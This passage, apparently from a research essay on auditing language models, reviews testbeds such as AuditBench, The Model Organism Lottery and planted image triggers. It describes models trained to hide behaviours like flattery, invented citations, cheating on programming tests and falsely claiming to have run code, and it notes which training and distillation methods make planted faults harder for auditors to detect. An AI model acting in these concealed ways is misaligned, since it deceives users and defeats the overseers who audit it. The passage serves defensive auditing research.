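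Suppose a tool names both planted fields in all 90 planted models and reports nothing in the controls, but finds 28 of the AND pairs, 30 of the OR pairs and 4 of the XOR pairs. The tool passes for OR and fails for XOR, and the result for AND is undecided. Its perfect score for naming the fields does not change these verdicts.

The naive method should find every AND and OR pair, because the planted fields have the largest main effects. It should also report the same pairs in all the matching controls, and so fail the test. If it passes, the testbed is flawed.

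Later rounds can vary the factors that this version holds fixed. Reducing the second difference from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 with the main effects unchanged would show where each tool stops detecting the interaction. For AND, a second difference of 4 gives logits of −5, −3 and 3, halfway between those of the original and its control. Making each field rare in the data used to train the SAEs and transcoders would show how many examples those tools need.

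In another round, the tester could fine-tune ten plants per gate into a language model, with the records written as sentences. The tester would then have to check the wording for clues. When Ma, Luo and colleagues replaced the names in their prompts with random symbols, the accuracy of classifiers that relied on surface wording fell from 76–88 percent to 25–34 percent. The tester should also check that the behaviour doesn't leak into unrelated prompts. In the trained models that Szablewski and colleagues reported, it leaked into an average of 0.14 percent of responses. They also had a language model try to guess the quirk from ordinary outputs, and excluded from their main results a group of models in which it often succeeded, because finding those quirks doesn't require an interpretability tool.

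The small testbed can't show that a tool's false alarm rate is low enough for a large SAE. Its 90 controls contain 4,050 pairs that don't interact. Even if a tool reported none of them, its true false alarm rate could still be about 0.07 percent per pair, or some 99,000 false alarms among 134 million pairs. A tester could get a better estimate from SynthSAEBench by defining an output as a weighted sum of the 16,384 known features. No pair would interact in that output, so every reported pair would be a false alarm.

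## What testbed results tell an auditor

Testbed scores come from planted mechanisms, but an auditor needs to know how often a tool would find a mechanism that arose in ordinary training. That rate could be much lower. Several tests of planted behaviours give evidence about the difference, but few of them plant an interaction, and none scores a tool on whether it reports one.

### Twelve planted image triggers

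Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger was present. They planted 12 triggers: four pasted patches (such as a smiley emoji), four styles applied to the whole image (such as jellybeans), and four ordinary objects (such as a fork). Nine tools then produced images meant to resemble each trigger, and 100 people per tool tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. People were right 47 percent of the time with the best tool and 49 percent with the output of all nine. With all nine, 96 percent recognised the sandwich trigger, but at most 12 percent recognised any one style.

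Four of these triggers are part of an interaction. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but it should have no effect on other images. To teach the network that both the star and the wallet are needed, Casper and colleagues also trained it on correctly labelled images of other things with the star added. However, people only had to recognise the star, and five of the nine tools started from images of wallets. The test therefore measured whether people could find one feature of the interaction, often with a tool that had already been given the other.

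### AuditBench

*AuditBench* applies the same idea to language models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

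An investigator agent, run by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model and can use one additional tool. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any matches the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
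| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text instead of answering a chat message. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target model's answer. For both techniques, the helper model writes many varied prompts, which the agent seldom did on its own.

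None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Five other tools do, including SAEs and activation oracles, and their value depended on how the researchers trained the target. On models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. When the researchers combined demonstrations with KTO, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split for a newer method, which isolates the largest change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. This method greatly improved results on the document-trained models, but its results stayed near the baseline on those trained on demonstrations.

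Agents also sometimes failed to use the right evidence when a tool provided it. In a model that cheats on programming tests, an SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's reports on another model described its growing enthusiasm during conversations, which agents misread as sycophancy. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time on these false leads. *AuditBench* uses the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool shows and what the agent concludes.

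The success rate also doesn't count false alarms. An agent can submit nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the test can't measure how often an agent would report one in a model without any.

### Why a trigger is not an interaction

None of the 14 behaviours is a controlled interaction. In several, a single feature triggers a reaction. For example, a request for sources on AI safety leads to an invented citation. To plant an interaction, a tester needs a second feature that changes the effect of the first, and has to check all four combinations, with each feature present or absent.

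The behaviour that comes closest to a planted interaction is Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Suppose the two features are whether a piece of work has flaws and whether the user works at Anthropic, and the output is whether the model criticises the work. If a normal model criticises only flawed work, this one does so only when the work is flawed and the user is not from Anthropic. The second difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, so the features interact. But the benchmark does not vary them separately or include a matched model without the interaction, and the agent gets full marks for noticing that the model favours Anthropic's researchers.

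The 720 decision-tree models that Zhong and colleagues trained are more relevant, because a rule that tests several fields usually makes them interact. When a model had not been trained to explain itself, an agent that saw only ten of its answers predicted 75.0 percent of its other decisions correctly. Adding RelP, an attribution method that uses gradients, raised this to 79.7 percent. For rules with four fields, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0 to 56.7 percent, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent, not far above guessing. An auditor could therefore learn much more about which fields matter and still not know how the model combines them.

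Zhong and colleagues also checked whether an auditor could do as well by asking the model for its reasons. For models trained to explain their rules truthfully, asking gave 81.8 percent accuracy, better than any internal tool. For models trained to cite irrelevant fields, it gave 73.1 percent, slightly worse than using the ten answers alone. If a testbed omits this comparison, an auditor can credit a tool with finding something that a simple question would have revealed.

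### One behaviour, seven training methods

The differences between training methods in *AuditBench* might arise because some models show their behaviours more strongly than others. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, which uses 61 model organisms (models trained to have a known behaviour for use in tests). Each has one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. All are small models built on OLMo2-1B or Gemma-3-1B.

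Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model. They use conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk included in the data, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident. Nearly all the other models showed their quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated model with the same quirk.

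Besides activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues tested three tools on these models:

- Steering exaggerates the average difference between the internal values of the trained model and the original, then looks for the quirk in what the model writes.
- The logit lens translates internal values into the words they would predict if the model stopped at that layer.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes that later layers would make.

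They also tried SAEs but found too little signal to include them in the main results.

The oracles' success rate averaged 41.1 percent overall but only 10.8 percent after integrated training, which usually gave low scores with steering as well. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended to make quirks harder to find, lowered the oracles' score in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Models with the submarine quirk were harder to interpret when a language model had written the training data, although they showed the quirk just as often.

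The 96 distilled variants learned a quirk from a teacher model's conversations. Oracles found the quirk in only 5.6 percent of tests on variants whose teacher had learned it from pairs of answers, compared with an average of 16.3 percent for all trained teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to find, and that a distilled model doesn't pick up this style from its teacher's ordinary writing.

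These results are a serious problem for any detection rate that comes from a single planting method, because the same tool found some behaviours several times as often as others that looked equally strong from the outside. The best results generally relied on comparing the trained model with the original, but an auditor may have no version known to lack the fault. Each quirk has one trigger and one reaction, so the study can't show how much detection rates would vary for interactions.

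### Criteria for a valid model organism

Damage from the training may cause some of this variation. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a valid model organism. It should show the behaviour only when the trigger is present, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce reasoning and internal values that do not obviously differ from the original's.

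They applied these criteria to 80 of the decision-tree models. On average, the models kept 85.7 percent of the original model's chat quality score and 46.7 percent of its natural reasoning score. Retraining them on pairs of answers recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens's performance correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. A tool may therefore fail on a planted model partly because the planting damaged the model.

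The pattern does not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models with one of three medical biases, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in the Jacobian lens. Among models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality showed fewer signs. These results are all correlations, so testers can reasonably use the criteria to reject damaged models but not to correct a tool's score.

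They also suggest a partial repair, moving the trained weights part of the way back to their original values. In one model with an age bias, keeping 80 percent of the weight change left the bias at full strength and improved the validation scores. Keeping 60 percent or less made the bias too weak to count as planted.

For an interaction, the first criterion has to cover all four combinations of the two features, as with the payment agent.

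### Behaviours that no tester planted

The most direct way to test whether success carries over is to try the same tools on behaviours that researchers didn't create for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to know the facts. An uncensored model supplied the answer key of more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions.

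Only some of the techniques that had worked on planted behaviours also worked here. Text completion, the most successful technique in *AuditBench*, was again among the best. Having the model write the user's messages produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning, and SAEs gave no clear benefit, although both had helped with planted models. The comparison is imperfect because the task here was to recover facts rather than identify a behaviour, and because the developers had trained the censorship deliberately, though not for a test.

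An earlier audit suggests why SAEs might do better on planted models. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the best team used SAE features to find the source of a model's hidden objective with 90 minutes of one researcher's work. The features led to training documents that described the objective. Anthropic later found that a simple search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well, and the only team without access to that data failed. A fault that arose by accident may have no such documents. But when the model put chocolate in an omelette, SAEs revealed features connected to the hidden objective, while a search for the recipe found only other recipes.

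One newer method has worked on both kinds of behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small fraction of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more readily. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training 5 percent of the weights produced this behaviour at 64 percent of the level produced by training all of them. Two behaviours that an extensive search had failed to find in the model stayed at zero.

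This is encouraging, but Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often the method misses a behaviour or gives a false alarm. The method also doesn't reveal when the behaviour occurs. For the payment agent, it might show a tendency to falsify reports without pointing to either the log or the payee.

### From a testbed score to an audit

Suppose a tool has found 90 percent of the interactions in a testbed, and an auditor runs it on a new model and it reports none. To conclude that the model probably has no dangerous interaction of this kind, the auditor has to accept five premises:

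1. The testbed's models contained the planted interactions, and the answer key was correct.
2. The score counted reports of interactions, and not just of the features or triggers involved.
3. The testers planted enough interactions to measure the rate precisely, and the tool's users didn't know what they had planted.
4. The auditor uses the tool as well as the testers did.
5. An interaction in the new model would be about as easy to find as the planted ones.

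Testers can meet the first three by using a design like the one proposed in the previous section. The fourth is doubtful given how often the AuditBench agent misread good evidence, but auditors can test it by practising on planted models. The fifth is the weakest because it concerns models outside the testbed, and the *Lottery* results show that it can fail even between two models with the same behaviour. Deliberately concealed mechanisms may be even harder to find.

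A calculation shows how much the last premise matters. It assumes that one model in ten has a dangerous interaction and that the tool gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. The lower two rates in the table are the oracles' averages for trained and distilled models in the *Lottery* study, used here as if they were detection rates for interactions.

| Detection rate in models like the one audited | Chance of a dangerous interaction after the tool reports none |
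|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 41.1% | 6.4% |
| 16.3% | 8.9% |

With the lowest rate, the audit has barely changed the 10 percent chance that the auditor started with.

An auditor depends much less on the testbed when a tool reports an interaction. If the tool identifies the log and the payee as the interacting inputs, the auditor can run the agent on all four combinations and see whether the report is false. This check works however the interaction arose and whatever the tool's average score. When the tool reports nothing, the auditor has nothing to check. The testbed detection rate matters most in this case, but it is also hardest to transfer to the audited model.

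### Failure and success on an easy plant

Zhong and colleagues argue that failing to detect an easy planted interaction is a bad sign for a tool, but this applies only if the interaction really is easy to detect. A damaged model may be harder to interpret than a normal one, and distilled models are harder to interpret than those trained directly. If every tool misses an interaction, the problem may be how it was planted. A miss is stronger evidence against a tool when another tool finds the same interaction.

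Testbed failures are most useful to an auditor when their explanation applies to every network. A tool that ranks features by their main effects will miss a balanced XOR whether or not it was planted, so the auditor doesn't need to assume that the audited model resembles the testbed. Activation oracles also fail on distilled models, but the only explanation offered is a suggestion about writing style, so it is harder to predict where else they will fail.

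Success on an easy test shows that a tool can detect a planted interaction in at least one kind of network, but not how many interactions it might miss in others. Casper and colleagues point out that planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and response, which may make planted faults much easier to find than real ones. Success is stronger evidence if it holds across planting methods. A tool that finds the same XOR in compiled, fine-tuned and distilled models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

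### The case for testbeds and the case against

Testbeds are good at exposing blind spots and false alarms, such as those the older rule produced in the intersectional audit. Many blind spots, such as missing an OR when corrupting one input at a time, result from how a tool works, so they apply to real models too.

Testbed results are less reliable for ranking tools. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped the agent with some models made it worse on others that had the same behaviours. Still, ranking tools across many kinds of planted model is better than choosing one because its explanations look convincing. Testbed results are least reliable for predicting the detection rate in a real audit, which is the number an auditor most wants.

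Another objection is that researchers tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures. If the benchmarks contain only triggers, tools may get better at finding triggers without getting better at finding interactions. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own criteria, which testers could satisfy without making their models more realistic. These are good reasons to use several testbeds and change them regularly, but auditors still need planted models because they would have no measured error rate without them.

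Anthropic compares its exercise to capture-the-flag games, in which security experts practise breaking into systems. Before each audit, auditors could run a similar exercise: use several training methods to plant interactions in copies of the model they are about to examine, then give the copies to colleagues who don't know what was planted. The testbed would then match the real model in size and design, although a planted interaction may still be easier to find than one that arose by itself. If the colleagues miss most of the planted interactions, the auditor should place little weight on finding none in the original model.
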